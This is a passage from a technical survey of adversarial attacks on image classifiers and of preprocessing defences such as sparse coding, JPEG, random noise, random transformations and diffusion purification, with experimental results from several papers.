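Sun and colleagues also tried the attack most relevant here, perturbing the sparse coefficients themselves and building the attacked image from the result. On CIFAR-10, using FGSM with a perturbation of 4% of the image's L2 norm, this attack reduced accuracy to 25.15%, compared with about 87% for an ordinary FGSM perturbation of the same size applied to the pixels. Adding adversarial training to the defence raised accuracy under the coefficient attack to 56.28%.

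This is the most direct evidence that a perturbation built in the defender's coefficients gets past a sparse defence. But the coefficient attacker knew the whole defence, including its dictionary, while the pixel attacker knew only the classifier. The 62-point difference therefore combines the effects of the domain and of that extra knowledge.

### Rounding the coefficients to plus or minus one

The defences of Marzi and Sun both pass on the values of the coefficients they keep, so a small change to a large coefficient reaches the classifier. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, close this route by passing on only the sign. Their defence for CIFAR-10 works as follows:

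1. Cut the image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels.
2. Compare each patch with 500 patterns learned from clean images, which gives 500 coefficients.
3. Keep the 15 largest in absolute value.
4. Set a kept coefficient to zero if it is below a threshold, and otherwise replace it with +1 or −1, times a constant for that pattern.
5. Feed the result to a small network that restores the image format, and then to the classifier. The two train together on clean images.

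In the four-pixel example earlier, an attacker got past thresholding by raising a Haar coefficient from 6 to 7. This defence turns both values into +1, so the change disappears.

The designers set the threshold according to the largest pixel change they expect, $\varepsilon$. If no pixel changes by more than this, the coefficient for a pattern $p$ can move by at most $\varepsilon\|p\|_1$, and the threshold is three times that. So no coefficient can switch from +1 to −1, and only those with magnitudes between two and four times $\varepsilon\|p\|_1$ can cross the threshold. The attacker can also try to push a coefficient into or out of the top 15. In both cases, the best targets are now borderline coefficients rather than the largest ones.

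Bakiskan and colleagues compared the defence with adversarial training on the same ResNet-32 classifier. The white-box attacks used a smooth replacement for the rounding step and 100 random restarts.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | Sparse front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.66 | 79.41 | 85.45 |
| White-box, L-infinity limit 8/255 (%) | 0.00 | 43.27 | 37.33 |
| White-box, L2 limit 0.6 (%) | 0.00 | 52.09 | 60.47 |
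| Boundary attack: average L2 size needed | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.04 |
| HopSkipJump: average L2 size needed | 0.31 | 2.08 | 3.43 |
| ZOO: success rate (%) | 100 | 100 | 7 |

HopSkipJump is a later decision-based attack, and ZOO is a score-based attack that estimates the gradient one pixel at a time. An MSE of 0.001 on CIFAR-10 equals an L2 size of 1.75, so both decision-based attacks needed perturbations well above that limit. By this measure, the front end resisted black-box attacks far better than adversarial training did.

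Yet the white-box attacks found smaller adversarial examples. A change of 8/255 in every pixel has an L2 size of 1.74, and such changes fooled the system on more than half the images it had classified correctly. The boundary attack's changes averaged 3.04, so it probably often stopped far from the nearest adversarial example. HopSkipJump certainly stopped early on the adversarially trained network, where its changes were more than twice the L2 size of the boundary attack's. ZOO failed because changing a single pixel slightly moves no coefficient across a threshold, and Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge that ZOO's failure alone doesn't show the defence is secure.

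All three black-box attacks also search with pixel changes or pixel noise. A boundary attack of this kind had already failed against ordinary JPEG, while the low-frequency version made progress. A fair black-box test of the sparse front end would draw its sideways steps from low-frequency waves or, better, from the borderline coefficients. An attacker who knows the design could estimate those coefficients by learning a similar set of patterns from public images.

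## The case that knowledge of the pipeline matters more than the domain

An attacker who targets the borderline coefficients of a sparse defence gets past it by knowing how the defence works. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, make the same argument about every operation a system applies before classification. They conclude that a decision-based attacker gains more from identifying the operation than from using a better attack algorithm. On this view, a low-frequency attack succeeds because its directions happen to survive the cleaning, and an attacker who knows the cleaning step can find such directions in any domain.

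### How a cleaning step wastes queries

Most of their tests use HopSkipJump, which estimates a gradient from labels alone. The attacker starts from an image $x'$ on the decision boundary, adds small random steps to it, and asks whether the label is still wrong. Let $\phi$ be +1 if it is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x' + \alpha u_i)\, u_i .$$

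A cleaning step can spoil this estimate. If it maps $x' + \alpha u_i$ and $x'$ to the same image, the label can't change and the attacker learns nothing from the query. If it removes only part of $\alpha u_i$, the attacker still attributes the result to the whole of $u_i$, including the part that never reached the classifier.

In the main example, the system shrinks a 1024 × 1024 photograph to 224 × 224 pixels by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps about one pixel in 21. After 5,000 queries to a ResNet-18, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.7 without resizing and 28.5 with it.

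The 28.5 comes from the attack's default settings, and tuning reduced it to 16.5. A perturbation spread evenly over the photograph would explain the rest of the gap. Only 224²/1024² of its energy would reach the classifier, so its L2 size would have to be 1024/224, or 4.6, times as large. The measured ratio with tuned settings, 16.5 to 3.6, is also 4.6.

Measuring the perturbation by its L2 norm makes resizing look more protective than it is, because the large photograph has 21 times as many values as the small one. The perturbation's MSE is 0.000087 on the large photograph and 0.000086 on the small one, so the speckle is about equally faint in both. Rounding and JPEG give a fairer test because they don't change the image's size.

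### Attacking the small image directly

An image that is already 224 × 224 passes through the resizer unchanged. The attacker can therefore shrink the photograph first and run any decision-based attack on the small version. The remaining task is to turn the small adversarial image $x'_m$ into a large one that stays close to the original $x$. Sitawarin and colleagues call this the bypassing attack. Its last step solves

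$$\min_z \|z - x\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad t(z) = x'_m .$$

For a centre crop, the attacker pastes the attacked centre back into the original border. Resizing computes each output pixel as a weighted average of input pixels, which amounts to multiplying the image by a matrix $M$. The best change to the large photograph is then

$$\delta = M^{+}(x'_m - Mx), \qquad M^{+} = M^{\mathsf T}(MM^{\mathsf T})^{-1}.$$

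The matrix $M^{+}$ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change that has the required effect. Suppose a resizer averages two pixels, so that $M = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $M^{+}$ is the column $(1, 1)$. To raise the output by 0.1, the attacker raises both pixels by 0.1, a change with an L2 size of 0.14. Changing only one pixel would require a change of 0.2. If the resizer instead keeps only the first pixel, $M^{+}$ is the column $(1, 0)$ and a change of 0.1 is enough.

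This calculation needs no queries, and it cut the average L2 size from 16.5 to 3.7 for nearest-neighbour resizing and from 25.5 to 6.0 for bilinear resizing, which averages four pixels. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, had already built a black-box attack that accounts for resizing, and found that most defences designed for the resizing step were ineffective against it.

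### Steps that survive rounding

The bypassing attack doesn't work for rounding, because the rounded images form a grid with no room for small steps. For rounding and JPEG, Sitawarin and colleagues use a biased-gradient attack:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ and compute $t(x' + \alpha u)$ on the attacker's own computer.
2. Query the system with this cleaned image. Cleaning it a second time changes little or nothing.
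3. Credit the answer to the direction from $t(x')$ to $t(x' + \alpha u)$, which is the step the classifier saw, instead of to $u$.
4. Average many such answers into a gradient for the cleaned image, and convert it into a gradient for the input using a smooth approximation of $t$.
5. When the attack ends, search for the smallest change to the original image that gives a similar cleaned image and keeps the label wrong.

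For example, suppose a system rounds coefficients to whole numbers, so that 0.45 and 0.10 both become 0. Adding 0.1 to each gives 0.55 and 0.20, which round to 1 and 0, so only the first change reaches the classifier. An attacker who doesn't account for the rounding would treat both changes as equally useful, while one who knows about it would count only the first.

The table compares the two attackers, each with the best settings found, by the average L2 size of their perturbations. QEBA is a targeted variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random steps at low resolution and enlarges them, which makes them smooth.

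| Cleaning step | HopSkipJump, untargeted: unaware | HopSkipJump, untargeted: aware | QEBA, targeted: unaware | QEBA, targeted: aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |

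Knowing the cleaning step matters most when the cleaning is strong. At JPEG quality 100 this knowledge makes little difference, but at quality 60 it reduces the untargeted perturbation to a sixth of its size and the targeted perturbation to two fifths.

At quality 60, the untargeted attack even needs a smaller perturbation than it does without JPEG, 1.5 compared with 3.6. One likely reason is that an attacker who knows where the rounding boundaries lie can use JPEG to amplify the perturbation, as in the rounding example, where a change of 0.1 moved the first coefficient by a whole step. Compression also makes the classifier less accurate, so some images probably start closer to the decision boundary.

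Against JPEG at quality 60, the unaware HopSkipJump attack reached an L2 size of 9.2 with ordinary pixel noise in 5,000 queries. That is an MSE of 0.00056, below the 0.001 that Guo, Frank and Weinberger count as imperceptible. In their test, by contrast, the pixel version of the boundary attack made no progress against milder JPEG compression. Pixel noise can therefore get past JPEG if the attack is good enough and its steps are the right size.

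The results depend heavily on step size. With the default setting, the unaware attack got down only to 29.2 and the aware one to 22.2. Raising the setting from 10 to 100,000 lowered these figures to 9.2 and 1.5. Tuning alone therefore helped more than knowledge alone, and the aware attacker had a large advantage only after tuning. But Sitawarin and colleagues found that knowing the cleaning step also narrows down which settings to try.

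More queries do not make up for not knowing the pipeline. In tests of up to 50,000 queries, QEBA stopped improving after about 10,000, and the version built without knowledge of the pipeline never caught up.

Knowledge of the pipeline helped less against neural-network compressors. With one in front of the classifier, the untargeted perturbation fell from 25.1 to 15.8, but QEBA's targeted perturbation fell only from 78.6 to 75.8. These networks alter an image again when they process it a second time, so the classifier receives a slightly different image from the one the attacker sent.

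### Knowledge compared with smooth steps

Sun's attack on sparse coefficients did far better than the pixel attack, but the attacker also knew more about the defence. The QEBA experiments separate these two advantages, because Sitawarin and colleagues ran the attack with pixel noise and with smooth noise, each with and without knowledge of the cleaning step. The figures are again average L2 sizes, and those for smooth noise use the best resolution.

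| Cleaning step | Unaware, pixel noise | Unaware, smooth noise | Aware, pixel noise | Aware, smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 64.9 | 52.7 | 28.3 | 21.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 71.8 | 56.4 | 33.6 | 28.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 138.7 | 90.5 | 29.7 | 19.4 |
| Centre crop, 256 to 224 | 34.0 | 22.2 | 29.5 | 19.6 |

Against JPEG, smooth noise alone reduces the perturbation by 19%, knowledge of the pipeline alone by 56%, and both together by 68%. Against the centre crop, smooth noise reduces it more than knowledge does (35% versus 13%), because the crop hides little from the attacker. The value of knowing the pipeline therefore depends on how much the cleaning step removes.

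Nearest-neighbour resizing is the clearest case in which low-frequency perturbations do not pass through. A smooth perturbation changes every pixel, but the resizer discards 95% of them. The smooth-noise attack that doesn't account for the resizing ends up with a perturbation 4.7 times as large as the attack that does, which is almost the full increase expected from spreading the perturbation evenly.

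The low-frequency attack is a special case of this scheme. If $t$ is a low-pass filter, then $t(x' + \alpha u) - t(x') = \alpha\, t(u)$, which is low-frequency noise. The biased-gradient attack against a low-pass filter is therefore a low-frequency attack, and it uses the same directions that Guo, Frank and Weinberger guessed.

Smooth noise helped less behind JPEG (19%) than behind a crop (35%), which suggests that low frequencies don't help mainly by surviving JPEG. However, QEBA kept one small step size throughout, and small steps may vanish in the rounding even if they are smooth. The low-frequency boundary attack uses much larger steps. The comparison also covers only targeted attacks on a single network. After 5,000 queries, even the best perturbation against JPEG had an MSE of 0.0029, so the comparison is weak evidence about attacks that people cannot see.

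### Identifying the cleaning step

An attacker who doesn't know the cleaning step can work it out by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues begin with two images that receive different labels and repeatedly halve the difference between them, checking the label each time. After about 40 queries, the images differ by one brightness step in one pixel and still have different labels. Almost any further change to both images will give them the same label.

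The attacker then guesses a cleaning step, such as JPEG at quality 75, and alters both images in ways that this step would erase completely. If the guess is correct, the classifier receives the same two images as before and the labels still differ. If the guess is wrong, the alterations reach the classifier and the labels will probably match. Repeating the check with new alterations makes the result more certain.

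They tested this on public models hosted by Hugging Face, sampling ten for each experiment. Identifying a common resizing method took an average of 49 queries, compared with 52 for a centre crop, 70 for a JPEG quality between 50 and 100, and 632 for resizing to an arbitrary size. The attacker makes these queries only once per system, so they add little to an attack that uses 5,000 queries per image.

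The method needs a list of candidates that includes the right one, which is reasonable to assume for standard operations but less so for a private denoiser. It also assumes that the same image always gets the same label. If the cleaning is random, the labels of two such similar images will vary from query to query even when the guess is correct.

### Cleaning finished images or every query

Experimenters test cleaning against query attacks in two ways, and the results mean different things. In one, the attacker queries the undefended classifier $f$ until an image $x'$ succeeds, and the experimenter then applies the cleaning step $t$ and checks $f(t(x'))$. In the other, every query goes through the cleaning step, so the attacker sees the output of $f(t(\cdot))$ throughout the attack.

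Cleaning finished images favours the defender, especially when the attack is precise. Let $m$ be the distance from $x'$ to the decision boundary. If cleaning moves the image towards the boundary by more than $m$, the correct label returns. An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation drives $m$ towards zero, so almost any disturbance can undo it. A less precise attack that overshoots the boundary will look stronger because its $m$ is larger.

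In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) cleaned images from four query attacks after the attacks had finished. They used rounding to 4 bits, a small median filter or JPEG at quality 75, and found that even such mild cleaning made most of the attacks ineffective. In one example, HopSkipJump made a ResNet-152 label an airship as a sea cucumber with 63% confidence. Rounding restored the correct label with 68% confidence, and the median filter and JPEG each restored it with nearly 100%.

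They explain that most of these attacks stop as soon as the label changes. As expected, the boundary attack failed against every defence. SimBA also stops at the first wrong label, but no defence reduced its success much. They ran SimBA with a fairly large step size of 0.5, so its last step may have carried many images well past the decision boundary.

An attacker can guard against this by continuing past the boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong label, which makes the perturbation slightly larger. This is unnecessary if the attacker includes the cleaning step in the search and keeps only images that the pipeline mislabels after cleaning. A fixed cleaning step then cannot restore the correct label to the final image. It can only make the search slower or the perturbation larger.

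In the work described earlier, Das, Shaham, Aydemir and their colleagues all cleaned images after the attack was finished. Guo, Frank and Weinberger applied JPEG inside the attack loop, so their results are better evidence about an attacker who can query the defended system. Testing on finished images is still realistic when the attacker prepares on a public copy of the model and the defender has added a cleaning step to the deployed one.

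### White-box breaks and copied pipelines

White-box tests show the most extreme effect of knowing the pipeline. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on hiding or scrambling the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partially by replacing the cleaning step with a smooth function and averaging over random choices.

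One of the six was the set of image transformations proposed by Guo, Rana and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy with this defence to 0% using a typical change of 0.005 per value, an MSE of 0.000025. They also reduced accuracy to 0% with random resizing and padding, the runner-up in the 2017 NIPS competition, while limiting the change to each pixel to 0.031.

These attacks needed the real cleaning step, but no special frequency band or wavelet. They became much weaker or useless when a smooth function replaced that step in the whole computation instead of only in the gradient calculation. The results show that adversarial examples exist, but a black-box attacker still has to find them without gradients.

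Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that a defence only hides its gradient. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Another is that an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit.

An attacker who copies the pipeline falls between one with full access and one who runs a query loop. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) sent training images to nine defended systems, trained a substitute on the returned labels, and attacked the substitute with six gradient methods. They call this an adaptive black-box attack. The attacker adapts only by learning how the defence behaves and doesn't need to know its design.

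On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network, whichever gradient method the attacker used. The same was true of seven on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The defences closest to the topic here were among the weak ones:

- Feature Distillation, a modified form of JPEG, gained 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had all the training data. In the other tests it was about as accurate as no defence, or worse.
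- ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks, gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and an average of 8.8 points on Fashion-MNIST.
- Barrage of Random Transforms applies a random sequence of operations, including JPEG, noise and denoising. It gained at least 12 points on CIFAR-10 against the best-informed attacker, but with ten transformations its accuracy on clean images fell to about 48%.

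The most successful defence, Buffer Zones, runs several classifiers on differently transformed copies of the image and rejects the input if they disagree. It gained up to 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points on clean images.

On Fashion-MNIST, Mahmood and colleagues also compared a substitute model trained on the defence's outputs with one trained on the original labels, using the same network, data and attack. Training on the defence's outputs raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points against seven of the nine defences, including Feature Distillation and ComDefend. The attacker therefore gained from knowledge of the pipeline without changing domain.

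They left out query attacks altogether, on the grounds that a little random noise is enough to stop them.

### Noise on every query

Defenders rely mainly on randomness against an attacker who knows the pipeline, because the attacker can know that a system adds noise without knowing what the next noise will be. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength $\nu$ to each image it receives.

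Suppose a score-based attacker takes a step of size $\sigma$ in a random direction $u$ and compares the margin $\ell$ before and after. The two queries receive different noise, $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the attacker measures

$$\frac{\ell(x + \sigma u + \nu v_1) - \ell(x + \nu v_2)}{\sigma} \;\approx\; g \cdot u + \frac{\nu}{\sigma}\, g \cdot (v_1 - v_2),$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. The approximation treats the margin as linear near the image. The first term is the slope that the attacker wants, with a typical size of $\|g\|_2$. The second is error, with a typical size of $\sqrt2\,(\nu/\sigma)\,\|g\|_2$. When the defender's noise is as strong as the attacker's step, the error is 1.4 times the signal. When it is five times as strong, the error is seven times the signal.

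The attacker can repeat both queries $r$ times and average the results. Because the noise is independent each time, averaging cuts its variance by a factor of $r$ and its typical size by a factor of $\sqrt r$. The error shrinks to the size of the signal after $r = 2(\nu/\sigma)^2$ repeats, which is 2 when the noise and the step are equally strong and 50 when the noise is five times as strong.

For a gradient estimate, though, repeating a direction is a poor use of queries. An attacker who can afford $Q$ pairs of queries can test $Q/r$ directions, and the squared error of the whole estimate is roughly

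$$\frac{k\,\|g\|_2^2}{Q}\left(r + \frac{2\nu^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of values in the image. This is smallest at $r = 1$, because a new direction averages out the noise just as well and adds information of its own. Noise then multiplies the number of queries needed by $1 + 2\nu^2/\sigma^2$, or three when noise and step are equally strong. Qin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of queries that grows similarly, as $(1 + \sqrt2\,\nu/\sigma)^2$. They also conclude that averaging does little to defeat the defence.

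Noise thus makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The attacker can also take larger steps, and when both strengths were 0.01, NES almost never failed. But larger steps make the estimate of the slope less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES, and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the Bandit attack, which reuses information from earlier steps. The defender can't add unlimited noise either, because strong noise lowers accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise.

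Noise also interferes with decision-based attacks. Byun and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that these attacks keep the image close to the decision boundary, where even a small disturbance can flip the label. The attacker can no longer tell whether a step or the noise changed the label.

### Random crops and rotations

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, replace the noise with a random change of geometry. The system either crops each queried image at random, to no less than 80%, and enlarges it again, or rotates it by up to 10 degrees in either direction. They tested both against the square attack, a random search that recolours square patches, with a pixel limit of 0.05. To average out the randomness, the attacker repeated every query 10 or 50 times, using up to 100,000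 or 500,000 queries per image in total.

All their classifiers were adversarially trained, so the table shows what randomness adds to adversarial training. In the first two columns of results, the defender combines the predictions from 10 random passes on ImageNet and 50 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the defender makes a single pass.

| Added to adversarial training | ImageNet, 10 repeats: robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 50 repeats: robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 50 repeats, single pass: robust accuracy (%) |
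|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 18.1 | 46.1 | 37.4 |
| Random crop | 27.5 | 48.4 | 26.4 |
| Random rotation | 25.6 | 49.8 | 39.0 |

Random geometric changes, such as crops and rotations, did better than noise in both main tests and lowered accuracy on clean images less. On ImageNet, that accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.9% with crops, 59.1% with rotations and 56.7% with noise.

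With a single pass, most of the gain on CIFAR-10 disappears, and random crops leave the system worse off than adversarial training alone. A likely reason is that the attack tests its image at every iteration and needs to succeed only once, so a system that sometimes makes random mistakes gives it thousands of opportunities. More of the gain remained on a sample of 200 ImageNet images, where a single pass gave 24.0% with crops and 26.0% with rotations, compared with 10.5% for adversarial training alone. The strongest results therefore require the defender to run the classifier 10 to 50 times per image.

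Randomness can also help defences that watch for series of similar queries. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* found that adding random crops to these defences reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

### Low-frequency steps under noise

Gaussian noise should interfere less with low-frequency steps than with pixel steps. The noise typically changes the margin by $\nu\|g\|_2$ whichever direction the attacker tests, but the effect of the step itself depends on its direction. The white-box results of Guo, Frank and Weinberger implied that, on a ResNet-50, a random step in the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies changes the margin about five times as much as a random pixel step of the same L2 size. The signal would then be five times as strong relative to the noise, and the attacker would need only 1/25 as many repeats to measure it equally well.

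This prediction appears untested. The square attack offers weak support, since Ali and colleagues describe it as the strongest attack against random noise, and its large patches of uniform colour consist mostly of low frequencies. But it is also among the best attacks on systems without noise, so its success may have other causes.

Rotation would disrupt low-frequency steps more. Turning a 224 × 224 image by 10 degrees moves the pixels in the middle of each edge by about 20 pixels. The shortest waves in the low band repeat every 16 pixels, so near the edges they can end up completely out of phase with the original. Only much longer waves would stay aligned across the whole image, and the white-box attacks restricted to very long waves often failed even without a defence.

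## Diffusion purification and the low-frequency attacks on it

Adding random noise to every query slows an attacker down, but the defender can add only a little because the classifier has to tolerate it. A diffusion purifier adds far more noise, then uses a generative network to remove it before the image reaches the classifier. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. Its supporters argue that it should work against attacks in every domain because the purifier is trained only on ordinary images, not on attacks.

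### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is built around a network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise of any strength from ordinary images. Starting from pure noise, it generates new pictures. To clean a picture, the defender starts from the incoming image instead:

1. Choose a diffusion time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise).
2. Fade the image slightly and add noise:
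$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I),$$
where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows.
3. Let the network estimate the noise, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat the third step until the time is back at 0, then classify the result.

For ImageNet, $t^*$ is usually 0.15. With the standard noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.79, and the noise has a standard deviation of 66 brightness steps out of 255 once the faded image is scaled back to its original range. That is about 16 times the most that an attack limited to 4 steps can change a pixel. For CIFAR-10, $t^*$ is usually 0.1, which gives noise of about 43 steps.

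A longer diffusion time hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. It also takes more computation, since the network may have to run 100 times or more per image. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a successor to DiffPure, describes this amount of computation as a serious obstacle to practical use.

### Why fine detail goes first

Gaussian noise stays evenly spread after an orthonormal transform, so it reaches every DCT or wavelet coefficient an attacker could change. This is the best argument that diffusion purification works against attacks built in any domain.

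But photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so the same noise hides some parts of the picture much better than others. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio for each frequency $(u, v)$:

$$\text{SNR}(u,v) = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,|x(u,v)|}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,|\epsilon(u,v)|}.$$

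They use the Fourier transform, a relative of the DCT that describes each wave by its amplitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests lie). They approximate the variance of the phase shift caused by the noise as $1/\sqrt{1 - 1/\text{SNR}^2} - 1$. The phase of a low-frequency wave ten times as strong as the noise shifts by about 4 degrees, while that of a higher-frequency wave only twice as strong as the noise shifts by about 23 degrees.

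The denoiser then has to decide how much of each noisy coefficient to believe. If a coefficient has a typical size of $s$ in photographs and the noise has size $\nu$, the best linear estimate multiplies the noisy value by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \nu^2}.$$

Anything the attacker added to that coefficient shrinks by the same factor. 99% of the perturbation survives where the photograph is usually ten times as strong as the noise, and 1% survives where it is a tenth as strong. A diffusion network does much better than this linear rule because it detects edges and shapes, but it still has to generate most of the fine detail and can copy most of the broad light and dark areas.

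An attacker also gains by concentrating the perturbation in fewer coefficients. At the MSE limit of 0.001, a perturbation spread over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image changes each coefficient by 0.032, an eighth of the noise. If it is spread over only the 2,352 low-frequency coefficients, it changes each one by 0.25, about as much as the noise does. Purification should therefore remove high-frequency speckle first and low-frequency patterns last.

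### Tests with frequency attacks

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested DiffPure on attacks that add to the pixels, multiply the Fourier amplitudes (which they call magnitudes), shift the phases, or do all three at once. The attacks use gradient descent to raise the classifier's error while keeping the L2 size of the change small. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers, using three samples of 512 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

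| Attack | ResNet-50: no purifier | ResNet-50: purified | ViT-B/16: no purifier | ViT-B/16: purified | Swin-B: no purifier | Swin-B: purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.69 | 70.08 | 80.47 | 75.98 | 84.57 | 78.83 |
| pixels | 1.17 | 64.29 | 0.16 | 74.54 | 0.07 | 77.31 |
| magnitude | 12.96 | 67.06 | 1.89 | 74.71 | 0.00 | 77.34 |
| phase | 12.73 | 67.02 | 1.92 | 75.03 | 0.00 | 77.41 |
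| all three | 1.04 | 64.26 | 0.07 | 74.67 | 0.00 | 77.25 |

On the ResNet-50, purification raised accuracy under the magnitude attack from 12.96% to 67.06%, about three points below the accuracy on purified clean images. The perturbations on the ResNet-50 were mostly high-frequency, while those on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B lay mainly in the middle and low frequencies. Surprisingly, purification still brought accuracy on those two networks to within about 1.5 points of its level on purified clean images.

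These attacks apparently didn't account for the purifier, because their objective uses the classifier's output only on the unpurified image. That makes this a gray-box test by the definitions used here. The objective also heavily penalises the size of the change, so the attack probably stopped close to the decision boundary, where purification easily undoes it. The results show that DiffPure removes small perturbations in several parts of the spectrum when the attacker hasn't accounted for it.

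The comparison with adversarial training has the same weakness. Amerehi and Healy report an average accuracy of 66.21% for a purified ResNet-50 and 39.53% for an adversarially trained one. But an attack computed only on the classifier's output ignores the purification step, whereas the adversarially trained classifier is the whole defence.

A purifier's performance also depends on the images it was trained on. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that DiffPure, with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, had a robust accuracy of 89.45% on CIFAR-10 images but 69.0% on CIFAR-100 images. Part of the drop is probably due to the harder task, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. But accuracy also fell when a purifier trained on CIFAR-100 cleaned CIFAR-10 images.

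### Purifiers that protect the low frequencies

Pei and colleagues argue that DiffPure damages the picture more than it needs to. In their measurements across several models and attacks, adversarial changes to both amplitude and phase grew with frequency. Their method, FreqPure, therefore keeps much of the low-frequency content of the incoming image. At each step of the denoising, it does the following:

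1. Estimate the clean image and split it into amplitudes and phases.
2. Replace the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the incoming image.
3. Move each low-frequency phase to within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the incoming image's phase.
4. Keep the network's own high frequencies, rebuild the image and continue.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, add a different way of noising the image to FreqPure. They divide the spectrum into bands, compute the average amplitude $M_i$ in each, and give the band a weight of

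$$w_i = \frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon_0},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights differ and $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. Weak bands, which are mostly high-frequency, get the largest weights. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map over the pixels, and the map multiplies the Gaussian noise.

Multiplying independent noise by a map over the pixels changes where in the picture the noise is strong, but on average leaves it equally strong at every frequency. The formula therefore doesn't quite serve its purpose, which is to direct the noise at fragile frequencies. FreqPure is the part of MANI-Pure that treats frequencies differently.

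| CIFAR-10, CLIP ViT-L/14 classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, L-infinity limit 8/255 (%) | BPDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no purifier | 94.73 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| DiffPure | 86.52 | 85.35 | 84.96 |
| FreqPure | 91.77 | 90.82 | 87.89 |
| MANI-Pure | 94.14 | 92.19 | 88.67 |

Protecting the low frequencies clearly helps on clean images, but the robust accuracies are harder to believe. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack is only about one point below its clean accuracy, which suggests that the attack hardly got through the purifier. Other researchers have lowered DiffPure's accuracy far more with the same pixel limit, though on other classifiers.

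Huang and colleagues also include no low-frequency attack. Such an attack would seem particularly well suited to getting past FreqPure, which copies the low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked image and keeps the low-frequency phases close to that image's. Pei and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that copying the phases unchanged would preserve the perturbation, so they let the phases differ from those of the attacked image by up to $\delta$.

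### Gradients that steer the purifier

A white-box attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step. If $J_1, \dots, J_n$ are the matrices that describe how each step's output responds to its input, the gradient of the loss for the incoming image $x$ is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sqrt{\alpha}\; J_1^{\mathsf T} J_2^{\mathsf T} \cdots J_n^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla_{\hat x} \ell ,$$

where $\hat x$ is the purified image. Storing the whole computation takes more memory than a graphics card has, and early tests of DiffPure used approximations. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, stored only the intermediate images and recomputed one segment of the purification at a time. They also added a loss that pushes the images in the denoising phase away from those in the noising phase. With a pixel limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from the 70.64% that an earlier attack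 had left to 46.88%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025) criticise both the theory behind the defence and its tests. The theory treats the purifier as a fixed projection onto the set of natural images, so it should almost never return an adversarial image, which lies outside that set. This assumes that the denoising network behaves correctly on every input, but it is a neural network like the classifier, and an attacker can mislead it too.

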